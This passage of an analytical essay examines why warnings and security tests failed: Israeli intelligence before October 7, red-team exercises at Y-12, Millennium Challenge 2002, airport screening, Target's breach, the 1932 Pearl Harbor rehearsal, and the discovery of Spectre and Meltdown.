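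In emails that The New York Times saw, an intelligence officer in the Gaza Division praised V.'s analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and proposed waiting patiently. V. replied that a scenario had also seemed imaginary before the 1973 war. Some colleagues agreed with her, but none of the July emails predicted an imminent war, and V. did not dispute the common view that Sinwar was not interested in one.

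The Jerusalem Post gives further reasons for the cool reception. V. had done the research on her own initiative, and Unit 8200's main job is to collect information rather than interpret it. She had also been warning of an invasion since 2022, and none had come.

That last reason is reasonable in itself. Suppose an officer gave V.'s view a one-in-five chance of being right, and thought that if she was right, Hamas had an even chance of attacking within a year. After a quiet year he should lower his estimate to 0.1/0.9, or about 11 per cent. But he would not have known how close Hamas had come to attacking. The army later learned from captured documents and prisoners that Hamas had nearly invaded in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Military intelligence had warned of danger in April 2023, but when nothing happened, officers dismissed the warning as a false alarm and a waste of resources.

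V. warned again in September. The head of the devil's-advocate unit also warned, four times in the three weeks before the attack, that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relayed a Channel 12 report. The unit was doing the job Israel created it for in 1974, and two of the warnings went to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government.

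In the same weeks, the army appointed red teams to question its assumptions about Hamas, including the belief that the group was deterred. Ynet reports that the teams delivered their conclusions at the end of September and largely agreed with the prevailing view of Sinwar as a pragmatist. Further conclusions were due in November.

### Betts's argument

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts had given reasons to expect something like this. He argued that the leaders who read intelligence analysis most often make the worst mistakes, while analysts sometimes do and the people who collect the intelligence seldom do. Evidence before an attack is ambiguous, and leaders interpret it in light of policies they have already chosen. New procedures don't remove the ambiguity, and they usually have drawbacks that can cause a different failure.

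An army that always assumed the worst would mobilise at every alarm. This would be expensive and might provoke the war it feared, and after enough false alarms its leaders would stop believing them. This partly happened in Israel in 1973. Israel raised its readiness that spring against a possible Egyptian attack, but no attack came. Zeira had predicted this, so his opinion carried even more weight that October.

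Colleagues know that a devil's advocate's job is to disagree, so they can hear the objection, feel that they have been open-minded and carry on as before. If the unit would have written a memo whatever Hamas was doing, the memo's existence is also no evidence about Hamas. Readers have to judge its arguments, and those who already hold the prevailing view will probably find them weak.

The events of September 2023 fit Betts's argument well. The devil's advocate reached the right people but did not change their minds. The red teams had official permission to disagree and ended up agreeing. They may have made matters worse, because a belief looks stronger after it survives a challenge.

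However, one surprise in fifty years cannot show that the unit was useless, since its successes, like the Red Cell's, may be invisible. Readers may also have ignored the September memos because they had too little time or no forces to spare, rather than because dissent had become a ritual.

Betts concluded that reforms could improve intelligence only at the margins, and that states should expect to be surprised again. Israel's army has since moved toward that position. Fabian's *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7* reports that in October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said the army was using a surprise war as its reference scenario for readiness. The army wants to be ready "even when deterrence and warnings fail", and to plan for what enemies can do rather than what they seem to intend.

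### The case for better procedures

V.'s case is the main difficulty for Betts's argument. Nobody had assigned her to disagree. She had evidence and believed her conclusion, and an organisation with better procedures might have made use of her. A panel of former officers led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's investigations and interviewed 80 officials. In November 2025 it concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of information, "quite the opposite" (quoted in Lappin, *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*).

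Several of the failures were also ordinary. The officers who read Jericho Wall in 2022 did not know about the earlier versions, so they thought the plan was new, when Hamas had been developing it for years. Sources told Ynet that if commanders had known its history, Southern Command might have asked for more troops and got them. Nobody briefed the new chief of staff, and nobody followed up on an order that Finkelman gave. Preventing much of this would have taken no unusual imagination, only an index of old documents, a proper handover and a deadline.

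According to the Jerusalem Post, the army's intelligence investigators recommended keeping specialists in their jobs for longer, so that someone would remember the older plans, and creating a post devoted solely to warning of general war. They also favoured a stronger devil's-advocate unit, though not as a major solution. The unit is due to grow to the size of a brigade and review nearly all of military intelligence's work. Betts's objection seems to apply more strongly to that change than to the others, since a larger unit will produce more dissent for busy people to read.

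Officials conceded privately to The New York Times that large reinforcements in the south could have blunted or even prevented the attack. This is the reformers' best argument, because extra troops on the border, like strong cockpit doors, would have helped without a forecast of the date or any theory about Sinwar. But soldiers cost more than doors, and the army would have had to take them from somewhere else. According to Zitun, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the army three months before the attack to concentrate on Iran, Lebanon's Hezbollah and the West Bank.

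Better procedures would probably have put the plan's full history and V.'s evidence in front of Halevi, but it is much less certain that he would have believed them. According to Kan, the belief that Hamas was deterred had lasted through three chiefs of staff and several heads of military intelligence. Preparing for just a quarter of the 60 crossing points would have required less trust in V., and that number would still have been roughly double the army's highest estimate.

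### Which kind of miss it was, and what remains in dispute

This was a discounted route. Military intelligence had the plan in detail. Officers with the power to prepare for it received it, but most of them judged that Hamas could not or would not carry it out. Some events, especially Finkelman's order of July 2022, are closer to an unheeded route.

The Israeli army had the idea for such an attack in writing beforehand, including the number of breaches. Yet when the army released its findings, a military official said, "We did not even imagine such a scenario", according to Sasipornkarn (2025), in *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*. Inbar, in *Examining the failures of Israel's intelligence on October 7*, called it a colossal failure of imagination among the analysts. That phrase fits in its wider sense, but not in the sense that nobody had thought of the attack.

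One of the army's investigations of February 2025 concluded that nobody had detected any sign of the attack, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". This is consistent with V.'s warnings only if it refers to the attack on that particular date. Accounts of her last warning differ. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, quotes an email from late September or early October in which she said the plan had been practised and wrote that "the sword is coming". The Jerusalem Post understood that she had not pressed a warning of any sudden threat, and that she and the Gaza Division officer had agreed to keep discussing the subject.

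The most political dispute is about what Netanyahu knew. According to Ynet, as relayed by Newsbeast, his military secretary received the April 2018 intelligence report on whether Hamas was preparing a large attack deep inside Israel. Netanyahu's office told the state comptroller, Israel's public auditor, that he had never received or heard of the Jericho Wall document before the war. In a later memorandum, he acknowledged receiving the 2018 report and quoted a passage that described such an attack as unlikely at the time. Both statements could be true, because the 2018 report and the 2022 Jericho Wall document are different, but he had received a warning about the idea of such an attack.

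No body with authority over both the army and the government has settled these questions. Fabian's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel* reports that Netanyahu's coalition has refused a state commission of inquiry, arguing that it should wait until after the war and that a commission chosen by the head of the Supreme Court would be biased. The Media Line's *Who Is To Blame for October 7 Failures?* reports that an independent civil inquiry blamed the government for letting Qatari money reach Hamas and the army for thinning out its troops on the border. In May 2025 the comptroller said that a High Court injunction had delayed his core reports for over a year.

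The army's first investigations did not cover its handling of Jericho Wall. In November 2025 Zamir gave that subject to a panel under Roni Numa, another retired general. The panel had two months to finish and no mandate to examine politicians. Numa was still investigating in July 2026, when Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reported his criticism of the army's reliance on technology. He said that some units had believed a speech-to-text system could replace listeners who understood Arabic.

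## Red-team exercises that missed the real attack

In September 2023, the Israeli army's red teams argued about what Hamas wanted. Defenders can also run more physical tests, sending people to storm a building, smuggle a fake bomb or sink a simulated fleet. These exercises leave less room for opinion, but they have failed too, often for reasons that had little to do with how inventive the mock attackers were.

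### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores bomb-grade uranium for the US Department of Energy. Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the uranium building. Oak Ridge Today reported that they allegedly spray-painted slogans and splashed human blood on it. They also hammered on the wall, and guards who heard the noise thought they were maintenance workers.

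Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the safest sites in the country. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that official reports had described its security systems as working properly since at least 2010. Many of those reports drew on the contractors' self-assessments. In May 2012 a separate DOE office had found a high probability that the site would detect intruders, but that office had examined only the alarm system.

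The monitoring system received every alarm during the break-in, according to Exchange Monitor. But one guard checked the fence with a movable camera, which site rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the activists even though they were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. The first officer to drive to the scene told inspectors he noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

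A score for the alarms alone is a poor measure of how well a site catches intruders. If the sensors register 95 of every 100 intruders but guards properly check only one alarm in five, the site will catch 19 in 100, while a test of the sensors will still give a score of 95. Y-12's guards had some reason to distrust the alarms. Animals had caused many false ones, and members of Congress heard that this might have "numbed" the guards, according to Oak Ridge Today.

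Broken equipment made checking harder. A fixed camera covering where the activists entered had been out of service for about six months. Managers had not classed cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. When staff tested security devices, they checked only that each one sent a "feed", not that all its features worked. The DOE Office of Inspector General concluded that one broken feature, had it been working, would probably have exposed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone, but nobody could tell the inspectors how long it had been broken.

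Managers received a daily list of degraded equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the gaps. Federal officials said they could not make the contractor repair anything as long as the contractor had a stopgap, such as sending a guard to look. The subcommittee's chairman cited a task force's phrase for this arrangement, "eyes on, hands off", in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013).

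Fence sensors are meant to detect someone cutting a fence, so the route was in the threat model. The Washington Post reported that government investigators had warned of dead cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards in classified reports nearly two years before the break-in (summarized by Oak Ridge Today). By that account, the intruders took a known route after warnings went unheeded, and a more imaginative red team would have added little.

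### Guards who saw the test first

Y-12 also staged mock attacks that cost $50,000 to $85,000 each. Participants wore laser gear that registered simulated gunshots, so the guards knew an attack was coming. These exercises could test how well the guards fought, but not whether they would take an alarm seriously on an ordinary night.

Even the scores for the simulated fighting were doubtful. Before an exercise on 26 June 2003, computer simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of its four scenarios. They won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two participating guards had watched the simulations the day before. It called the results tainted and advised against relying on them. The manager noticed the problem because he could compare the score with a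 prediction. If the simulations had predicted four wins, he might have accepted the result.

Inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said managers had been leaking test details since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the mock attackers would hit and whether they would use a diversion. Others described guards who installed the batteries in their laser gear backwards or smeared its sensors with mud or Vaseline.

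The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no supporting documents. Two employees whom witnesses had named denied leaking anything. They said the company trained guards on the site's weakest points, which the exercises also attacked, and that a colleague could mistake that training for a leak. That is possible, but it would not explain the 2003 viewing. The guard company also helped plan the tests that its own staff then took, which made leaks easy.

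A second leak came to light at about 11 p.m. on 29 August 2012, when an inspector found a written test in a guard's patrol vehicle, a day before guards were due to take it. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that federal inspectors had sent the test, with its answers, to the contractor for comment, and that it was then emailed to the people it was meant to test. Guard supervisors said they had thought it was a training aid, which the inspector general found hard to believe.

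This happened a month after the break-in, so it cannot have caused the break-in or explain the earlier good reports. But it shows that contractors were still being allowed to see their own tests after the 2004 findings, even while Congress and the inspectors were watching the site.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In Millennium Challenge 2002, the red team found a serious weakness on its own, and the organisers reversed most of the result. US Joint Forces Command ran this $250 million war game from 24 July to 15 August 2002 to test new concepts for fighting wars. More than 13,500 people took part, some in live manoeuvres and others in computer simulations. The Blue force represented the United States in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red force, which represented a country resembling Iraq or Iran.

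In *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Jones writes that Van Riper struck first because he thought Blue was determined to go to war. He sent sensitive orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lanterns, so Blue had no radio traffic to intercept. Missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft then overwhelmed the fleet's defences. Jones reports that 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes, but OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* puts the fleet at only 16 ships.

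Van Riper (2002) reported in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that a retired officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had assessed the damage. The officer removed one cruiser from his list of losses after learning that a flaw in the simulation had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. The umpires recognised only four losses, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they had chosen the number to leave Blue with the "minimal ships needed" to continue.

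According to Jones, an umpire also said that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. That would give the umpires a reason to distrust the losses, whereas needing a fleet for the remaining two weeks would not. The umpire's claim has some support, because the umpires had let Blue's ships reach the Gulf unopposed before play began. Van Riper complained that this shortcut protected the ships on the way, but it also put them within his reach.

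General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, defended the organisers' decisions at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Millennium Challenge was mainly an experiment to test concepts, and that the opposing force was free-thinking but "not unconstrained". Real troops were waiting to take part, and the services could lend some ships and aircraft only briefly because they needed them for operations after September 11. Micah Zenko, the author of a book on red teams, told Jones that the live exercises could not have gone ahead realistically without the carrier group.

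This is a good reason to refloat the ships, since Red had already shown that the fleet was vulnerable and sending thousands of people home would have gained little, but it is a weaker defence of what followed. For twelve hours of every day, Red could not start a significant attack. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to his chief of staff. Van Riper recorded one message in which Red's air defences were told to "illuminate and absorb expected BLUE strikes", and to turn themselves off later if that did not work. Blue also fired advanced interceptor missiles, 67 more than the United States could have owned by the date of the scenario.

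Kernan told reporters before the game that it was "free play" and that Van Riper had a chance to win. Van Riper gave up his command and wrote that the later results showed little about how Blue's concepts would work against an enemy who could adapt. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its own review that the organisers had constrained free play to give Blue its victory, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*. Yet the *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* called the game the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

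Kernan told reporters that only two of the four main concepts the command had tested were ready to go forward. Van Riper called the game "rigged" in a 2002 Army Times article, but his detailed report remained classified. Jones asked for it in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it (National Security Archive, 2024). Jones writes that the surprise defeat foreshadowed the problems that American forces met in Iraq from 2003. Iraqi fighters also used cheap weapons against a richer army, but the resemblance is loose because they did not sink a fleet.

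### Covert tests at airports

Before the September 2001 attacks, the FAA had a red team that tried to get weapons and mock bombs past airport staff. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that the team had succeeded up to 90 per cent of the time and that the agency had done little about its findings. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, announced that year that an investigation had found that the red-team program was grossly mismanaged and that this endangered the public. The investigators did not substantiate Dzakovic's charge that officials had deliberately suppressed the results.

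Even if screeners had been better at finding the items used in those tests, they might not have stopped the hijackers. The 9/11 Commission found that the checkpoint guide at the time allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches, so a screener could have found one and handed it back. The red team was measuring how well staff enforced the rules, but the hijackers could plan an attack with items the rules allowed.

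In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers worked for John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who kept the detailed figures classified but told Congress that the results were troubling and consistent across airports. The testers were auditors with no special training in smuggling, so a skilled attacker would presumably have done at least as well.

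Three detections in 70 attempts is a rate of about 4 per cent. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 12 per cent, but even 12 per cent would be poor.

The TSA responded by retraining its staff and changing its procedures. ABC News reported in 2017 that staff had still failed around 80 per cent of the time in a new round of tests. If both figures are right, the detection rate had risen about fivefold. But nobody has destroyed an airliner since 2001 with a bomb carried through an American checkpoint, so a high failure rate in tests does not mean that attacks will follow. Few people may have tried, and some may have been deterred because they expected the checkpoints to work.

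### Target's certificate

Companies that accept payment cards must meet a security standard set by the card industry. Gregg Steinhafel, then chief executive of the American retailer Target, said the company had received its certification in September 2013. That November, thieves began copying card details from its tills and took about 40 million card numbers in under three weeks.

Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later reconstructed the attack from public reports. The thieves apparently stole a login from a refrigeration contractor, moved from there to the payment system, and installed software that read card numbers from each till's memory. The standard required encryption for card numbers that were stored or crossing public networks, but tills briefly held the numbers unencrypted while processing a sale. Visa had warned retailers about this kind of software earlier that year.

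Target had also bought software that could detect the intruders. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that it raised alerts on 30 November, before the thieves had moved most of the data out, but that security staff at headquarters did not act on them. People at Y-12 had also not responded to a working detector.

Card companies have argued that no breached firm has ever been found compliant at the time of its breach. This protects the standard's reputation but makes the certificate less useful, because a shop cannot know whether it is still compliant until someone breaks in. The argument has some force in Target's case. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that consultants Target hired after the theft found weak and default passwords, which the standard already prohibited. The certification may therefore have missed faults on its own checklist as well as dangers the checklist left out.

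### Ways in which exercises fail

A defender who receives a good score can look for each of the following failures, and most of them leave traces.

| Failure | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules exclude a route | Red could not start attacks for half of each day | A list of everything the attackers could not do |
| Umpires overrule the result | Most of Blue's fleet returned to the game | The original result, published beside the revised one |
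| Managers file the result away | The aviation agency did little with its red team's findings | A deadline for fixing each fault, and a second test |
| The test measures compliance, or one part of the system | Target's certificate and Y-12's alarm assessment | An unannounced attack on the whole system |
| Testers share the defenders' assumptions | NORAD's planners expected hijacked aircraft to come from overseas | Testers who did not design or run the defence |
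| Defenders see the test first | Two Y-12 guards watched the simulations | An independent prediction to compare with the score |

More inventive testers would help mainly where the rules or shared assumptions exclude an attack route from the exercise. They would not help a manager who already has the right answer but has not acted on it. Independence also has drawbacks. Federal inspectors showed Y-12's contractor the 2012 test partly because federal staff at such sites often lacked the knowledge to check it. Organisations that red-team their own AI models face a similar choice between testers who know the system and testers who have no stake in it.

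These cases show how exercises can go wrong but not how often, because they are not a representative sample. Investigators study a test closely after an embarrassing failure, while a test that led someone to fix a weakness seldom gets its own report.

### The rehearsal of Pearl Harbor

In February 1932 the US Navy and Army held a joint exercise to test the defence of Hawaii. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell, commanding the attackers, left his slow battleships behind and approached Oahu from the north with the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. He launched his planes before dawn on Sunday 7 February and surprised the airfields. On Sunday 7 December 1941, Japan's carriers also approached from the north and attacked early in the morning.

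Yarnell's exercise had avoided nearly every failure in the table. Its rules allowed the route, and he did not share the common belief that battleships would decide a naval war. But the exercise's reviewers doubted that carriers could attack Oahu against strong air defences without suffering serious damage. In a 1938 Navy exercise, planes from the *Saratoga* surprised the island again.

The rehearsals resembled the 1941 attack less closely than they now seem to. The main Pacific fleet was not based at Pearl Harbor until 1940, so the 1932 raid could not show what would happen to a harbour full of battleships. It also did not include the torpedoes that Japan adapted for the shallow water there. Still, it got the most important part right, and local commanders remembered the danger. In March 1941 Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who were responsible for Hawaii's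 air defence, warned that a dawn raid from carriers was the most likely form of attack and might come as a complete surprise.

Hawaii's defenders lacked aircraft. A study Martin sent to Washington in August called for 180 long-range bombers to search the ocean all around the island every day, probably more than the whole Army then owned. The exercise had identified the threat, but it didn't provide the planes or show whether Hawaii needed them more than other places did.

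Some precautions would have taken much less effort. On the morning of the attack, two soldiers at a radar station on Oahu saw a large group of aircraft approaching from the north and telephoned a warning. The officer who took the call assumed the aircraft were American bombers due from California and told the soldiers not to worry.

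## Spectre: an attack route that chip designers had not modelled

Of the cases so far, Spectre comes closest to an attack route that nobody had conceived of. Hawaii's defenders had twice seen carriers surprise the island in exercises, but processor designers had no such rehearsal for Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that became public on 3 January 2018. Both let a program read data it isn't permitted to access, such as passwords and encryption keys, by exploiting a technique that had made processors faster for about two decades. Fortune (2018) reported that the attacks threatened almost all devices, from phones to servers.

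### Caches and guesses

A processor carries out a program's instructions, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. In the time a value takes to arrive from main memory, the processor could carry out about 200 other instructions. Designers reduce this wait with a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Paul Kocher, one of the discoverers of Spectre, said at a 2018 workshop that caching frequently used data can make a computer 100 times faster or more, according to the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*.

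Even with a cache, the processor sometimes has to wait for a value that decides what it should do next. Suppose a bank's program pays a bill if the customer's balance is high enough and otherwise sends a warning. Programmers call this choice a branch. If the balance has not yet arrived from main memory, the processor saves its current state, guesses which path the program will take and starts work on it, which is called speculative execution. The processor keeps the work if the guess was right, which saves time. Otherwise it discards the work and returns to the saved state, having lost little time compared with waiting.

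The branch predictor, the part of the chip that makes the guesses, bases them on how earlier branches went. Assuming that a branch will go the same way as last time works well. More advanced predictors are right over 99 per cent of the time, according to *Paul Kocher*, McLellan's (2018) report on one of Kocher's talks.

### How an attacker reads one secret byte

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed how to get past a bounds check, the test a program makes to confirm that a table entry exists before looking it up. Suppose a program has a table of 16 entries and refuses requests for any entry beyond the sixteenth. If it looked up entry 5,000 anyway, it would read some other part of memory. Suppose that part holds one byte of a password. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and this one is 83, the code for a capital S.

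1. The attacker asks for valid entries several times, so the predictor's records show that the check usually passes.
2. The attacker makes sure that the table's length is not in the cache, and then asks for entry 5,000. The processor can't complete the check until the length arrives from main memory.
3. Meanwhile, the processor guesses that the check will pass and reads the byte 5,000 places along, which is 83.
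4. The program's next instruction uses that byte to choose an address in a second table, which has 256 widely spaced entries. The processor fetches entry 83, and a copy of it goes into the cache.
5. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the 83 and everything it worked out from it.
6. The attacker reads all 256 entries of the second table and times each one. Entry 83 arrives quickly because it is still in the cache, and the other 255 are slow. The secret is therefore 83.

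The attacker worked out the secret from a side channel, the time that each read took, without the program ever outputting it. By repeating these steps, Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes a second on a tablet computer, fast enough to read a 20-character password in two thousandths of a second.

The attacker usually needs to run code on the victim's machine, which is fairly easy because web pages routinely run small programs in a visitor's browser. The researchers wrote such a program, and it read private data from the memory of Google's Chrome browser. Chrome's developers had already made its clock less precise to hinder timing attacks, so the researchers built their own clock by having a second program count down continuously.

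Another form of Spectre, now called Spectre v2, exploits branches that can lead to many destinations, and it doesn't need a bounds check. The predictor stores recent destinations for these branches. An attacker fills the predictor with a chosen destination, and the processor then speculatively runs the code at that address inside the victim's program. The attacker picks a useful fragment from code the victim has already loaded, a method borrowed from attacks on software. The attack can work even when the victim's own code has no errors.

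Meltdown is a more direct attack that targets the kernel, the core of the operating system, whose memory ordinary programs are not allowed to read. On nearly all Intel chips made since 1995, a program could try to read kernel data, and the processor would fetch the data and use it in the next few instructions before blocking the access.

### Correct and still insecure

A processor's specification, called its instruction set architecture, defines what each instruction must do to the values a program can read. It does not cover how long an instruction takes or what remains in the cache afterwards. In the example, the processor met its specification, because the program rejected the request for entry 5,000 and all the values it could read were correct.

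Kocher told the workshop that Spectre was not a bug in the usual sense, because speculative execution worked as its designers intended and the problem lay in the design. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), a paper by Google engineers, likewise describes such leaks as "not mere bugs". Meltdown is harder to excuse because it depended on a flaw in how Intel's chips protected memory. Kocher and colleagues did not find Spectre to be limited to Intel.

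A chip maker could run a billion programs, compare their results with the specification, and find no trace of Spectre, because speculation never changes those results. A software auditor who read the victim's program would also find nothing wrong, since the bounds check is present and correct. Both findings would be accurate, but the password would still leak. Designers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because the processor undid their results.

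Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University who chaired the forum behind the workshop, described a computer as a stack of layers. Applications depend on the operating system, which depends on the instruction set, which depends on the circuits. Engineers make one layer secure by assuming that the layer below allows some things and forbids others. Schneider said that if the lower layer briefly violates an assumption and then reverses the violation, the violation may be essentially impossible to detect, but the layers above are no longer secure. A web browser's threat model can include every malicious script its developers can think of and still depend on an unwritten assumption that the processor won't read past a failed check.

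Kocher blamed Spectre on three gaps between the people who build hardware and software. Programmers learn that a processor carries out instructions one at a time, in the order written, and they rarely consider speculative execution. Security software relies on the hardware to execute code properly, but nobody has fully defined what that means, and chip designers do not always agree on it. Security experts rarely know hardware in detail, and few hardware designers specialise in security.

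The shortage of people who knew both fields probably mattered most, because someone who knew both could have noticed the other two gaps. It also allowed each side to assume that the other had dealt with the problem. *Failure of Imagination* gives a first-hand example of this assumption. A commenter on *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (Schneier, 2018) claimed that he and other hardware engineers had known about many weaknesses and assumed that the software side knew too. The comment is unverified and was made after the event, but it fits the gap that Kocher described.

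### Four reports in about six months

Jann Horn, a 22-year-old who looked for zero-days at Google's Project Zero, found both flaws in April 2017. He told Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June, according to a Bloomberg story that the Daily Herald reprinted as *Inside the semiconductor industry's meltdown*. Kocher, who had recently left a chip company, found Spectre after a colleague asked him whether speculative execution had any security implications. In December, researchers at Graz University of Technology and at Cyberus Technology each reported Meltdown. Intel told the Graz researchers that they were the fourth group to report this class of attack, according to a Wired article quoted by Gruber (2018). Kocher called the timing "a crazy coincidence" in the same article.

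The coincidence was smaller than it looked, because the last two teams had clues. Thomas Prescher of Cyberus started from a July blog post by Anders Fogh, a Danish security researcher. Prescher discussed the post with friends one night in late November, and by 2 a.m. he had code that supported Fogh's idea.

The Graz team had written KAISER, a Linux patch that hid the layout of kernel memory. In the autumn, the team noticed that engineers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft were working very hard on the patch without always explaining why. The team suspected the companies were hiding a much larger problem, tested for one on 3 December and found Meltdown.

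Horn and Kocher are therefore the clearest case of independent discovery, which Kocher also describes on his website (Kocher, in *Technical Projects*). But the technique had been in wide use for 15 to 20 years, so even two discoveries in one year need explaining.

Fogh explains in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (cyber.wtf, 2018) that the flaw was "ripe". Researchers had studied leaks through caches since about 2005. In 2013 a team showed that a processor did much of the work of reading kernel memory before refusing an ordinary program access, which let the program learn how that memory was laid out. By 2016 others had found that branch prediction leaked information too. Fogh compared the field to a map on which everyone records what they find, so everyone sees the same unexplored areas. By the end of 2016, he wrote, Meltdown was a single blind spot "surrounded on all sides".

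Kocher was less forgiving. "These should have been found 15 years ago," he said in the talk that McLellan attended, and not by someone working in his spare time between jobs. He was well placed to judge, having published one of the first papers on timing attacks in 1996. But even he took two decades to look into speculative execution, so it can't have been an obvious thing to do.

The two views are mostly compatible. A determined expert could probably have found Spectre in 2003, but few people had a reason to try. In an interview, *A CPU Researcher Explains Why It Took 22 Years to Discover Fundamental Chip Flaw* (2018), Fogh said that software had been much easier to attack in 2000 and that researchers could look inside software but not chips. Most rewards for reporting a flaw were about $1,000. He did most of his research after work, and got more time for it when his climbing partner was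 injured. Hackaday (2018) pointed out that a small team has only months to design a feature, while attackers can have 20 years to find a flaw in it, though in this case hardly anyone spent those years looking.

### A negative result and an ignored lead

Fogh had been trying to interest the Graz researchers in the theory since 2016. That August he discussed it with one of them, Daniel Gruss, at a conference in Las Vegas. Gruss told him that chip makers would have found such a glaring hole during testing and would never have shipped the chips. In November Gruss's colleague Michael Schwarz said much the same. Fogh tried again in March 2017, but they were sceptical and all three were busy.

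On 28 July 2017 Fogh published his failed attempt to read kernel memory from an ordinary program. He also mentioned unfinished work on what became Spectre and called it "Pandora's box", which drew little reaction. Fogh did not know that Horn had reported a working attack to Intel eight weeks earlier. According to the Daily Herald, Fogh's failure added to other researchers' doubts. He later thought he had simplified the experiment too much.

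The failed attempt was weak evidence that no flaw existed, since a researcher working in the evenings could easily fail to exploit a real one. The post was more useful as a description of an attack to try, and Prescher used it that way.

Gruss has blamed Intel for some of the delay. His team in Graz reported a related leak in 2016, and he told Dark Reading (*Could Intel Have Fixed Spectre & Meltdown Bugs Earlier?*, 2024) that Intel "could have had Spectre two years earlier" if it had investigated properly. Two years seems too long, because Horn's report reached Intel at most 17 months after anything Gruss's team sent in 2016. Gruss may have been counting to the public announcement.

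According to cyber.wtf, that line of research showed how kernel memory was laid out but did not reveal its contents. Both Intel and the people who reported the lead could have followed it further, and that summer Gruss did not believe it led to a serious flaw. His complaint is fairer as a criticism of how Intel treated outside researchers, and he says that treatment has since improved.

For the chip designers, "unconceived" seems the best label for Spectre until June 2017. A reader's comment under Schneier's post cites a 1995 paper, written under a National Security Agency program, that warned of a timing channel in the caches of Intel's processors. The warning covered one element of Spectre but not speculative execution, much as officials before September 2001 each considered one element of the plot.

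*Failure of Imagination* adds that chips based on ARM's designs already contained CSDB, an instruction that limits the use of speculative results. ARM's engineers may have foreseen part of the danger, though the instruction alone does not show what they had in mind. Designers had also received warnings for years about leaks through caches, so if we define the route broadly enough to include any such leak, "discounted" fits better.

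### New variants and the cost of fixing them

Once researchers knew what kind of flaw to look for, they found many more. Kocher and colleagues had suggested several variations in their first paper, including leaks through the time a multiplication takes. They concluded that almost any observable effect of speculation could leak secret data, and advised treating fixes in software or microcode (the updatable instructions inside a chip) as stopgaps.

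Intel and others disclosed several new variants in 2018. That November, researchers announced seven more, which they had found by classifying possible attacks and testing them systematically. Six other Meltdown-style attacks did not work, according to Schneier. In 2019 two groups independently revealed another set of flaws in Intel's chips, including ZombieLoad. AMD and ARM chips did not appear to be vulnerable, according to a Wired article quoted in *Meltdown Redux* (pbokelly, 2019).

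Fixes can slow computers down considerably because they often prevent useful guesses. McLellan reported that performance fell by half when Kocher put an instruction that blocks speculation into a single loop. Microsoft Office contains 24 million branches that might need such an instruction, and nobody can feasibly work out which of them are dangerous. The slowdowns in the table come from different tests, so they show the trend only roughly.

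| Disclosed | Attack | Processors affected | Slowdown from the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Spectre and Meltdown | Intel, AMD and ARM | 2 to 14 per cent in tests of Spectre fixes on newer Intel chips |
| July 2022 | Retbleed | Intel Core, 6th to 8th generation; AMD Zen 1 to Zen 2 | Up to 39 per cent on Intel, 14 per cent on AMD |
| May 2025 | Branch Privilege Injection | Intel from the 9th generation | Up to 8 per cent |
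| September 2025 | VMScape | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5; Intel Coffee Lake | Minimal in common uses |

### Each fix has its own threat model

Many later attacks succeeded because a fix relied on a false assumption. One defence against Spectre v2 is a barrier that clears the predictor's stored destinations before the processor switches to another program. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) showed that faulty microcode on some Intel chips left some of these destinations in place. This was an ordinary bug, and testing the barrier more thoroughly could have exposed it.

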